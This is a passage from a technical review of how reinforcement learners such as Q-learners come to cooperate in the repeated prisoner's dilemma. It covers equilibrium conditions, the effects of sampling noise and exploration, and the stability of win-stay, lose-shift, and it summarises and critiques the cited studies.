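Cooperating raises the chance that the two moves match from ε/2 to 1 − ε/2, a difference of 1 − ε. If the moves match, both players intend to cooperate in the next round; otherwise, both intend to defect. Because of slips, intended mutual cooperation is worth only (1 − ε)(R − P) more than intended mutual defection. After that round, the players' prospects are the same either way, since their moves are equally likely to match in both cases. Cooperation is therefore the better move if

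γ(1 − ε)²(R − P) > (1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)

Setting R = 1 and P = 0 gives the condition that Barfuss and Meylahn derived:

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

At ε = 0, this condition reduces to γ > T − 1. The denominator shrinks quickly as exploration increases, because slips make the penalty smaller and make it follow defection less reliably.

Their formula applies to Expected SARSA, which accounts for the learner's own future exploration. Ordinary Q-learning does not, so it assigns a slightly lower value to intended mutual cooperation. For Q-learning, one factor of (1 − ε)(R − P) in the inequality above becomes (1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S), which agrees with the Q-values that Meylahn and Schäfer calculate. The table gives the resulting thresholds for T = 1.5 and S = −0.2.

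| Exploration rate ε | Win-stay, lose-shift, Expected SARSA | Win-stay, lose-shift, Q-learning | Grim trigger, Expected SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.33 |
| 0.01 | γ above 0.51 | γ above 0.51 | γ from 0.34 to 0.99 |
| 0.1 | γ above 0.60 | γ above 0.62 | γ from 0.38 to 0.90 |
| 0.3 | γ above 0.93 | impossible | γ from 0.50 to 0.89 |

At low exploration rates, it hardly matters whether learners use Expected SARSA or Q-learning. At ε = 0.3, very patient Expected SARSA learners can still sustain win-stay, lose-shift, but Q-learners cannot.

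Grim trigger can also stop being an equilibrium when learners are too patient. Once both are defecting, a learner that cooperates loses a little in most rounds, but occasionally its partner cooperates by accident and mutual cooperation resumes. A patient enough learner will accept the repeated losses for that chance, so it stops following grim trigger. Always-defect, however, remains an equilibrium at every discount factor and exploration rate.

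### Limited memory in games with a known end

All of these conditions assume an open-ended game. If perfectly rational players both know which round is the last, they defect in every round, by the backward reasoning described in the first section. In 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman proved that players with limited memory need not defect throughout such a game.

Neyman modelled the players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its move in each round, and its next state depends on its current state and its partner's move. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

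In 100 rounds with the standard payoffs against a grim-trigger partner, the best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. An automaton needs 100 states to count the rounds for this plan. With 99 states, the latest it can begin defecting is round 99. It then gains 2 points in round 99 and loses 2 in round 100, so it does no better than by cooperating throughout. Defecting earlier would lower its total score. If both players are automata limited to 99 states, cooperation in every round can therefore be a Nash equilibrium.

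Neyman showed that some equilibria come close to full cooperation when the game is long enough, even if the number of states is the square or the cube of the number of rounds.

A Q-learner with one-round memory can't count rounds either. After mutual cooperation it is in the same state in round 3 as in round 100, so it can't learn to defect only at the end. This limit on rationality protects cooperation by preventing the last-round defection from which the backward reasoning starts. However, Neyman's proof concerns only which pairs of strategies are equilibria, not how learners would reach them.

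### How often learners reach the cooperative equilibrium

Win-stay, lose-shift is stable, but always-defect is also an equilibrium, so learners may end up at either. To find out how often they reach win-stay, lose-shift, Barfuss and Meylahn measured its basin of attraction, first for learners that respond perfectly to each other and then for learners that adjust gradually.

In the first case, each learner knows its partner's current strategy and switches at once to the best reply in all four states. Barfuss and Meylahn represent this process as a network with one node for each of the 256 pairs of strategies and an arrow from each pair to the pair that replaces it. An equilibrium is a node whose arrow points back to itself. They find that at most 1/64 of the nodes lead to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate.

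There are only four such pairs because, as argued earlier, a best reply depends only on what the partner is about to do. Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes one move after matching moves and the opposite move after differing ones, so it can be the best reply only to a partner whose next move also depends on whether the last moves matched. The only such partners are win-stay, lose-shift itself and its opposite, which cooperates only after the moves differed, and these two strategies form the four pairs. The opposite strategy is easy to exploit, since a player who defects alone can count on the partner to cooperate again.

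In the second case, the learners follow deterministic learning dynamics, so they still learn from exact averages, but with a learning rate α below 1. Barfuss and Meylahn started these learners from 250 random sets of Q-values at γ = 0.99. When both α and the exploration rate ε were below about 0.1, between 40% and 50% of the starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. At higher values of either, more than half led to always-defect. These results held in both games they tested (T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and T = 1.25, S = −0.25).

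Reacting less strongly to exact information thus made cooperation far more likely, plausibly because a learner with α = 1 replaces its entire strategy at once in response to a partner whose strategy is about to change too. With a smaller α, learners keep part of their old estimates and can change their behaviour in one state at a time. Chance fluctuations in the rewards can make cooperation even more likely, as the next section explains.

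In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two Q-learners that retain past experience and value the future also come to behave much like win-stay, lose-shift players. Otherwise, they start to tolerate each other's defections, and cooperation eventually breaks down.

Learners can also settle on a strategy that is not a best reply if they never get enough evidence against it. Usui and Ueda tested this by having a Q-learner with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01 play against a fixed grim-trigger partner. At γ = 0.2 the best reply is always-defect, since defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25, but the learner adopted grim trigger. The partner never cooperated again after the learner's first defection, so the learner could update the value of defecting on a cooperator only once per game. That update raised the estimate from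 0 to about 1.2, while the estimate for cooperating kept rising during mutual cooperation. When Usui and Ueda made the partner choose the wrong move 1% of the time, cooperation occasionally resumed, so the learner could test defection repeatedly and learned always-defect, as predicted.

Learners' starting values can matter just as much. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that Q-learners in repeated games can, with high probability, earn payoffs very close to a chosen target. So it cannot be proved in general that Q-learning leads to cooperation, or to defection, without assumptions about the learners' starting values.

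### An early experiment

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites published one of the first detailed studies of Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They varied how many past moves each learner could see, how long it kept exploring, and how it stored its Q-value estimates. Some learners used tables, and others used recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from much earlier rounds.

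Every learner found the best way to play against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. Two learners facing each other did much worse. Sandholm and Crites attributed this partly to the moving-target problem, since each learner's partner was also changing its play. Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best, but even they had difficulty cooperating. Later researchers often cited the study as evidence that independent learners do not cooperate without help.

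Barfuss and Meylahn's explanation is that the 1996 runs were too short and included too little exploration. This fits their own simulations, in which learners that updated after every round took on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation. It also fits Sandholm and Crites's finding that longer exploration helped. However, this evidence alone is not enough to conclude that longer runs would have produced cooperation in the 1996 experiments. The payoffs and discount factor also have to make a cooperative strategy stable, and some of those learners used longer memories or neural networks, to which the results for tables that remember one round do not directly apply.

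### Optimistic learners in self-play

Researchers have proved in one setting that Q-learners leave mutual defection for win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. The two players share one Q-table, so they always have the same strategy and change it at the same moment.

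The proof requires optimistic starting values, meaning values that are higher than what mutual defection actually brings. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate it with the pool game at a growth factor of 1.8 and γ = 0.6, where constant mutual defection is worth 5 and constant mutual cooperation is worth 9. Suppose the players do not explore and begin with these values:

| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
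|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 6.2 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 7.5 |

They also rate defection higher after a lone defection, so their initial strategy is always-defect. Learning then proceeds in three phases.

1. Both players defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. Once it drops below 6, they switch to cooperating in that state.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes alternate. This is the lose-shift strategy. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7.5 towards 6.5, and when it drops below 7, they switch to cooperating in that state too.
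3. Both now cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises towards 9. Nothing has changed their preference for defecting after a lone defection, so they have arrived at win-stay, lose-shift.

The proof holds only if the starting values lie in particular ranges. If the players had valued cooperation after mutual defection at less than 5, they would never have tried it. If they had valued cooperation after mutual cooperation at less than 6.5, they would have stayed with lose-shift, cooperating only every second round. Optimistic starting values help because the value players assign to defection falls as they defect, while the value they assign to cooperation stays high until they try it.

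Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result for players who explore. If α and ε are small enough, the players very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift, within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, so reaching it does not guarantee lasting cooperation. In their simulations, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds at each setting, smaller values of α and ε made cooperation more likely. At the highest exploration rate they tested, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 here, none of the runs led to cooperation.

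They explain that failure by saying that win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium. But the condition for Q-learners given above still holds at these settings, because the expected future gain from cooperating is about 0.32 and the immediate gain from defecting is only 0.20. It seems more likely that such frequent exploration disrupts the sequence of updates that leads to cooperation.

The shared Q-table is a strong assumption. Xu and Zhao's objection to identical starting values applies here too, since two independent learners would probably not switch to cooperation at the same moment. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs currently depend on self-play. They cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that learners with separate Q-tables can also cooperate most of the time, although these learners move between several strategies instead of settling on win-stay,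 lose-shift.

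## How random fluctuations shift learners from defection to cooperation

When learners with one-round memory update on exact averages, at most about half of their starting points lead to win-stay, lose-shift. When they update on samples of play, most pairs can end up using that strategy wherever they start. Barfuss and Meylahn attribute the difference to chance, since an unusual sample can reverse the order of two Q-values and so change a learner's strategy. Such samples dislodge some pairs of strategies more easily than others.

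### How a lucky sample changes a strategy

In one of Barfuss and Meylahn's games, T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and ε = 0.1. If both players' strategy is to always defect, each still cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds. Against such a partner, cooperating earns −0.14 on average and defecting earns 0.075. The partner's later moves do not depend on what the learner does now, so defecting is better by 0.215 in all four states.

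With exact averages, that lead never changes. But learners can instead play a batch of 4,096 rounds, average the results separately for each action in each state, and then move each estimate 30% of the way towards its average (α = 0.3). Only about ten rounds per batch follow mutual cooperation, and a learner cooperates again in just one in twenty of them. Its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is therefore based on only about one trial every two batches.

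If the partner happens to cooperate in that trial too, both players receive 1, which is 1.14 more than cooperating usually brings. No other trial in the batch dilutes this result, so each learner raises its estimate for cooperating by 0.34, more than defection's lead of 0.215. Both now prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they have moved from always-defect to grim trigger, even though their old estimates were correct.

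This requires both players to cooperate by accident in two consecutive rounds, which happens about once in 160,000 rounds. Later batches may undo the change. They may also reverse the order of the Q-values after mutual defection, and the pair then plays win-stay, lose-shift, which differs from always-defect only by cooperating after mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

It is harder for random fluctuations to move a pair of learners away from win-stay, lose-shift. For γ = 0.99, the table shows how many times per batch a learner tries the move it rates lower, and how large a lead the other move has that a misleading sample would have to overturn.

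| Both players' strategy | Previous round | Trials of the lower-rated move | Lead of the preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Both defected | 185 | 0.22 |
| Always-defect | One defected (each of two states) | 10 | 0.22 |
| Always-defect | Both cooperated | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both cooperated | 167 | 0.32 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defected | 18 | 0.32 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One defected (each of two states) | 10 | 1.02 |

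Always-defect is vulnerable to random fluctuations in one state, which players almost never reach and where defecting has no larger an advantage than it does elsewhere. Win-stay, lose-shift has no state as vulnerable, because its preferred move has the largest advantage in the states players reach least often. Random fluctuations therefore push pairs out of always-defect more often than out of the cooperative win-stay, lose-shift, and over time pairs accumulate at win-stay, lose-shift.

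### The batch-size experiment

Barfuss and Meylahn tested the effect of sampling in simulations by varying K, the number of rounds per update. At K = 1, learners update after every round, and as K grows, learning approaches deterministic dynamics. During a batch of K rounds, each learner acts on one table of Q-values, which stays fixed, and collects new estimates in a second table. It moves the first table towards the second only at the end of the batch.

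Barfuss and Meylahn started 1,000 pairs from random Q-values, with γ = 0.99, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80%, compared with 40–50% at best under exact averages. The shares playing always-defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, so pairs were reaching these strategies and later leaving them. From this, they suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable of the three strategies under noise.

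The usual summary, that noise doubles cooperation, may understate the difference. The 40–50% figure holds only for α and ε below about 0.1, and learners using exact averages cooperated less at the learning rate of 0.3 used here. A comparison at equal settings would therefore probably show a larger advantage for sampling.

The simulations also covered batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds with a range of learning and exploration rates. In a large proportion of these settings, nearly all pairs were playing win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. Few pairs cooperated at an exploration rate of ε = 0.3, and learners that explored very little took longer to cooperate. Higher learning rates led to cooperation sooner but sometimes left fewer pairs cooperating.

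Batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while learners that updated after every round needed about a million. With batches of 4,096 rounds, 100,000 rounds allow only 24 strategy updates. But batching may not be the only reason the batch learners were faster. The slower learners also had a lower learning rate (0.1 instead of 0.3), a slightly lower discount factor (0.98 instead of 0.99) and a much lower exploration rate (0.01 instead of 0.1). At that exploration rate, both players explore in the same round 100 times less often.

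### Whether noise is the cause

If fluctuations produce the extra cooperation, larger batches should eventually reduce it, but Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size in the range they tested. With α and ε of 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave high cooperation quickly, but other settings showed different patterns.

This is weaker evidence against their explanation than it appears. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds per batch reduces sampling error only by a factor of about three. The estimate at the weak spot of always-defect stays unreliable because it rests on an average of about an eighth of a trial per batch at 1,000 rounds and one and a quarter at 10,000. A learner would need batches of 800,000 rounds to base it on 100 trials. The number of updates also changes with batch size, since two million rounds allow 2,000 updates at K = 1,000 but only 200 at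 K = 10,000. A better test would keep the number of updates fixed and increase K until cooperation fell back to its level under exact averages.

Sampling adds noise, but it can also leave estimates outdated, because a batch learner gets no new evidence about a move it did not try. A deterministic learner updates every estimate at every step. Outdated estimates can sustain cooperation even without random errors, as they do for learners without memory. The experiment compares learners that have both noise and outdated estimates with learners that have neither, so it does not show how much each contributes.

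Barfuss and Meylahn left a formal theory of these fluctuations to future work. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues had calculated how long sampling noise takes to move a pair of simpler learners away from a resting point. Their learners played hawk-dove, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and each found out after every round what either move would have earned it. With exact averages, two identical learners settle into playing hawk half the time and stay there. Sampling errors create a slight difference between them, which grows until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove.

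The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. At the settings Realpe-Gomez and colleagues used, going from 10 to 1,000 rounds per batch adds about 900 updates. The resting point in their game was unstable from the start, so noise only had to move learners slightly away from it. To leave always-defect, however, a pair has to move against the direction of learning, and in the standard theory of small fluctuations, the waiting time grows exponentially as the noise shrinks. A modest difference in stability between two strategies can therefore cause a very large difference in how long pairs stay at each.

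### Comparing the smallest leads

Meylahn and Schäfer expressed relative stability as a formula for ordinary Q-learners that remember one round, update after every round, and never stop exploring. Such learners do not settle permanently, so the formula predicts which strategies they will play most of the time.

How long a pair of learners stays at an equilibrium depends on the size of the fluctuations and on the preferred move's lead over the alternative. Meylahn and Schäfer leave out fluctuation size, on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same everywhere. A strategy is most likely to break down in the state where that lead is smallest, so they compare the smallest lead under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest under always-defect.

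Under always-defect, the lead is the same in every state. It equals the payoff gap against a partner who cooperates only by accident:

(ε/2)(T − R) + (1 − ε/2)(P − S)

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the lead is smallest after the players have made the same move. It equals the difference between the two sides of the equilibrium condition for Q-learners in the previous section:

γF − (1 − ε/2)(T − R) − (ε/2)(P − S)

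where F is the expected benefit in the next round:

F = (1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)]

Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger of the two leads if

γF > (T − R) + (P − S)

The exploration terms on the right have cancelled. Solving for γ gives Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary:

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

(They multiply rewards by 1 − γ, which shrinks both leads equally and does not affect the comparison.)

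The boundary is stricter than the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. Without exploration, the strategy can last if γ(R − P) exceeds T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, keeps two defectors defecting, so win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than always-defect only if γ(R − P) exceeds the sum of T − R and P − S. In the donation game, both terms equal the cost c, so the required discount factor doubles from c/(b − c) to 2c/(b − c). If the benefit b is four times the cost, it rises from one third to two thirds.

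The table applies both conditions to a game with T = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, at ε = 0.1.

| Reward for mutual cooperation, R | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if γ exceeds | It is more stable than always-defect if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | above 1 (impossible) |
| 0.6 | above 1 (impossible) | above 1 (impossible) |

At R = 0.65, patient learners can sustain win-stay, lose-shift, but the formula predicts that they will spend more time defecting no matter how patient they are.

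At ε = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.90 for one of Barfuss and Meylahn's two games and 0.64 for the other. Their learners had a discount factor of 0.99, which is above both boundaries, so the formula agrees with what they found. They used Expected SARSA, for which the boundaries would be slightly lower.

### Theorem, conjecture and heuristic

The boundary is a heuristic. Meylahn and Schäfer proved a theorem about which strategies the same learners keep returning to, but it does not cover how long the learners stay with each one.

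According to the theorem, if the learning rate is small enough, the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to some strategy. The proof relies on exploration, which can produce any finite sequence of moves by chance. A learner's partner may therefore appear to follow any given strategy for a while. If this lasts long enough, the learner adopts the best reply to that strategy. The necessary coincidences can be extremely unlikely, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how often the learners return to these pairs.

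The proof also requires a very low learning rate. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.55, α must be below about 0.0003, and a higher γ lowers this limit further. The main simulations used α of at least 0.1, roughly 300 times the limit, so the proof does not cover the simulated learners, although the result may well hold for them.

Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time a pair spends at each combination of strategies settles to a fixed value that does not depend on where the pair started. If so, basins of attraction would not matter in the long run. The two studies' measures would also be connected, because the share of Barfuss and Meylahn's 1,000 pairs that are at win-stay, lose-shift at a late moment would match the share of time that any one pair spends there. Meylahn and Schäfer have not proved the conjecture, because one technical condition remains unverified, but their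 simulations support it when learning and exploration are fast enough.

The heuristic also assumes that fluctuations are about equally large at both equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge that this is not strictly true, since the size of the errors in Q-values depends on both payoffs and exploration. In the example from the start of this section, a partner's accidental defection at win-stay, lose-shift gives a cooperating learner about 2 points less than its Q-value predicted, counting the effect on the next round. The lucky accident at always-defect brought only 1.14 points more than predicted. For learners that update after every round, these shortfalls at win-stay, lose-shift are also more frequent than the lucky accidents at always-defect, because a learner at win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in most rounds. The smaller lead is therefore not always easier to overturn.

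### Testing the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters. For each combination, they ran ten pairs of learners for 200 million rounds. The pairs started from very different Q-values, including optimistic values, pessimistic values, and the exact values for each of the three equilibria.

They first looked for learning parameters at which 200 million rounds are enough to erase the effect of the starting point. They required the share of time spent at each main strategy to differ by less than five percentage points between the ten runs. Slow learners with little exploration failed this test because they could stay at one strategy for most of the run. The main simulations therefore used values of 0.1 to 0.2 for both α and ε, and discount factors of 0.55 to 0.85. A few combinations with high discount factors were still borderline.

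They measured the predictions' accuracy with the macro F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and at most 0.5 for a rule that always predicts the same outcome. They counted a setting as cooperative if pairs spent more time at win-stay-lose-shift, always-cooperate and lose-shift than at always-defect and grim trigger. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and moving it in either direction made the predictions worse. Accuracy hardly depended on the learning rate, which does not appear in the formula, but declined for more patient learners.

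This way of counting overstates cooperation, since a pair playing lose-shift cooperates only about every second round. The learners also spent only 77–90% of their time playing the five strategies, depending on α and ε. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore repeated the test using the players' moves.

| What the boundary had to predict | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whether both players defect in at least half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
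| Whether both players cooperate in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Whether they cooperate more than half as often as a win-stay, lose-shift pair would | 0.7–0.9 |

The formula thus predicts very well when mutual defection stops being the usual outcome, but much less well when mutual cooperation takes over. This is partly because, near and above the boundary, one learner cooperated while the other defected in a noticeable share of rounds. The learners split these roles evenly in the long run, so neither was exploited overall. Exploration also contributes, since even a pair that never leaves win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in only 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2.

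These results are good evidence that relative stability predicts where noisy learners spend their time. They do not measure how much noise adds to cooperation, because Meylahn and Schäfer did not run the same learners on exact averages. The boundary's score also fell to 0.82 when learning was slower, with α and ε both at 0.025, probably because starting values still influenced many pairs after 200 million rounds.

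### When noise produces cycles instead

Random fluctuations can raise average cooperation by moving learners from one resting point to another. If there is only one resting point, the fluctuations mostly make behaviour vary around it.

Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied this case in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each batch of rounds, the learners scored both moves by what each would have earned against the partner's actual moves. With batches of only ten rounds, individual runs fluctuated widely. The average of 1,000 runs still followed the path of learners that used exact average payoffs, so noise did not make the learners more cooperative.

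Memory loss, the rate at which old payoffs fade from the scores, did raise cooperation. In this model, the resting point depends only on the ratio of memory loss to the learner's sensitivity to its scores. That ratio acts as the temperature τ in the logit equilibrium. When memory loss equals sensitivity, τ is 1 and the learners cooperate about 23% of the time, as the Boltzmann learners in an earlier section did.

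The results are more complicated when learners choose between whole strategies. In Galla (2011), *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, two players repeatedly chose always-cooperate, always-defect or tit-for-tat for ten rounds at a time, with a small payoff penalty for using tit-for-tat. Without memory loss, learners that used exact average payoffs ended at always-defect. Moderate memory loss created another resting point, close to a mixture of always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, and learners spiralled towards it.

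The spiral follows from the payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, always-cooperate earns 3 per round, while tit-for-tat earns 2.92 after a 0.08 deduction for using it, so learners drift towards always-cooperate. Always-defect earns 5 against always-cooperate, so defection spreads next. But once a mostly defecting partner uses tit-for-tat more than about 10% of the time, tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect, and cooperation recovers.

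With exact averages, the spiral shrinks until the cycle dies out. Sampling errors keep the cycle going by pushing the learners away from the resting point. The errors and the cycle both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Averaged over many runs, the swings cancel and the result again matches learning without noise. Here too, memory loss causes the cooperation, and noise makes it come and go.

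When memory loss is weaker, always-defect and a cooperative cycle can both persist if learners use exact averages. In this range, learners with small batches moved through almost every mixture of strategies but rarely played pure always-defect. This resembles what Barfuss and Meylahn found, although Galla did not compare the stability of the two outcomes.

Evolving populations behave similarly, although their noise comes from the random births and deaths of a limited number of players. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, added win-stay, lose-shift to the three strategies and allowed players to make mistakes. In simulations with 12,000 players, the shares of win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect swung especially widely. Bladon and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift can be the most common strategy for a while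 even where always-defect dominates on average. Someone who watched for less than a full cycle could mistake this for stable cooperation. Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, found that sampling noise can also drive cycles when more than two learners share a public good.

### Random shocks to payoffs

Sampling noise comes from the way agents learn. Payoffs can also vary for outside reasons, as when the weather changes a harvest.

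Lévy noise, which includes occasional very large shocks, raises cooperation among Q-learners more than bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise does. *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning* (2022) proposes that this is because Q-learning accumulates the shocks over successive updates. Under Lévy noise, learners that had just defected came to value cooperating much more than defecting. This did not happen with Gaussian noise or without noise.

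Large shocks can reverse the order of two Q-values. At α = 0.1, a shock of 30 points moves an estimate by 3, more than the difference between most payoffs in these games. It is less clear why the reversals should favour cooperation. If the shocks affect both moves equally, they should raise the estimated value of cooperating as often as they lower it. Perhaps learners that have switched to cooperation are less likely to switch back, as in Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments, but accumulation alone would not explain that.

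### Misperceiving the game

Learners can also cooperate more because they cannot reliably tell which game they are playing. Barfuss and Mann studied two Boltzmann learners that face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in each round, with equal probability. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator. Each learner's observation of which game it faces is wrong with some probability. The learners use exact averages, so random fluctuations cannot move them between strategies, and any effect comes from the misperception.

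When both learners could tell perfectly which game they were playing, they defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt. A low error rate made them worse off, because they defected whenever they mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Above a critical error rate, it became stable for both to cooperate regardless of which game they perceived, and they then earned more than they had with perfect information. Mutual defection also remained stable, so the outcome depended on their initial strategies.

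An example shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has the standard payoffs, and the stag hunt pays 5 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose also that the partner always cooperates. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma and loses 3 in the stag hunt. If a learner sees a prisoner's dilemma and its observations are wrong with probability e, defecting gains 2(1 − e) − 3e = 2 − 5e on average. Once more than 40% of observations are wrong, cooperating is better even when the learner sees a prisoner's dilemma.

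The benefit depends on both learners being poorly informed. When Barfuss and Mann blurred only one learner's observations, that learner learned to cooperate in both games, while the other defected in every prisoner's dilemma and earned more than either would have if both had blurred observations. The table gives each player's average payoff in the example above, with the row player's first, assuming that players cooperate wherever mutual cooperation is stable.

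| | Other cannot tell the games apart | Other can |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot tell the games apart** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Can** | 5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

These payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma, in which staying ignorant is the cooperative move. Each player gains by learning to tell the games apart, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both learn than if neither does. Barfuss and Mann therefore suggest that useful uncertainty may have to come from the environment or from an authority that controls information, because competing agents are unlikely to preserve it themselves.

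## How much exploration helps and when it does harm

Unlike the sampling errors in the previous section, exploration is deliberate and does not shrink when learners average over more rounds. More exploration moves behaviour towards random choice, so its effect on cooperation depends largely on which action pays better when both players choose almost at random. Exploration can free a pair from mutual defection if that action is cooperation, but can end cooperation that would otherwise have lasted if it is defection.

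### Rewarding varied choices

ε-greedy and Boltzmann learners add randomness at the moment of choice. Entropy regularisation, which is common in actor-critic learning, builds it into the learner's goal. The learner maximises its expected value plus ηH, where H is the entropy of its choices and the entropy weight η sets how much variety is worth. At η = 1.5, the learner treats a coin toss, with its entropy of 0.69, as worth about 1.04 points more than a fixed choice with the same payoff.

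*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* derives how such a learner's preferences change. Let x be its probability of cooperating in some state, and z = ln[x/(1 − x)] the log-odds. Then, with time measured in suitable units,

dz/dt = D − ηz

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. The derivation assumes that value estimates adjust much faster than preferences, so D is accurate for the players' current behaviour and sampling errors play no part.

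Exploration makes an early preference for defection fade unless defection keeps earning more. A learner that starts at z = −4 cooperates 1.8% of the time. If the two actions then become equally good (D = 0), z stays at −4 without exploration. With η = 0.5, z rises to −0.54 after four units of time, and the learner cooperates 37% of the time. If defection instead keeps paying 1 point more, z settles at −1/η = −2, and the learner cooperates 12% of the time.

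The entropy weight η also determines how long the learner's memory lasts. A value difference from 1/η time units ago has 37% of its original influence on z. At the resting point, the learner chooses exactly as a Boltzmann learner with temperature τ = η would.

This decay can also stop learners from chasing each other endlessly. The same study simulated a two-state version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. With γ = 0.95 and no exploration, changing the starting policies by 0.001 eventually produced a very different path. With entropy regularisation, the players settled into choosing both moves equally often. In general, an equilibrium that mixes actions is stable if η exceeds the rate at which learning would otherwise amplify small deviations from it. The stable outcome need not be cooperative, however, and in the one-round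 prisoner's dilemma it is mostly defection.

### A prisoner's dilemma that damages its environment

Exploration has a larger effect when defection also harms the players' environment. In the study's main example, two players in a prosperous environment play a donation game with benefit b = 5 and cost c = 1. If either defects, the environment becomes degraded and neither earns anything until it recovers, which it does with probability 0.05 each round. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

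Cooperating costs 1 point, but if the partner cooperates too, it keeps the environment prosperous. The value difference in the prosperous state is therefore

D = −c + γx(V₊ − V₋)

where x is the partner's probability of cooperating, and V₊ and V₋ are the long-run values of being in the prosperous and degraded states. If both players always cooperate, V₊ is 40 and V₋ is 12.4, so cooperating is better by 23.8. If both cooperate only 13% of the time, the environment will almost certainly collapse anyway. Cooperating then loses about 0.94.

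Without exploration, cooperation and defection are both stable, and for two players who behave alike, the tipping point between them is 48% cooperation. With a little exploration (η = 0.5), about half of the starting policies in the study led to cooperation. At η = 1.5 all of them did, but at higher values strong cooperation weakened. Solving the equation for two identical players shows why.

| Entropy weight η | Cooperation where the players settle | Starting cooperation that leads to almost 100% |
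|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost 100% | Above 47% |
| 1.5 | Almost 100% | Any |
| 3 | 52% or almost 100% | Above 82% |
| 5.5 | 51% | None |

At η = 1.5, the pull towards random choice raises a defecting pair to about 50% cooperation, just above the tipping point. From there, the value of keeping the environment prosperous leads the pair to cooperate more. The same calculation gives this result for η between about 0.9 and 2. Above that range, a pair that starts near random play stays there, and above about 4.7 even an established cooperative pair returns to near-random play.

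Players stuck near random play earn almost as little here as a defecting pair, even though they cooperate far more often. At 52% cooperation, at least one player defects in 73% of prosperous rounds, so the environment is degraded about 94% of the time.

### What the environment supplies

In an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, D is always negative, so exploration cannot raise cooperation above 50%. The damaged environment makes D positive when the partner cooperates often enough, so cooperating becomes the better choice. Exploration only helps the players reach that level of cooperation.

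Patience matters for the same reason. At γ = 0.5, the tipping point rises to 64%, so random play falls on the defecting side. An entropy weight of η = 1 then leads every identical pair to about 31% cooperation, even those that started out cooperating. At γ = 0.9, the same weight leads every such pair to almost full cooperation.

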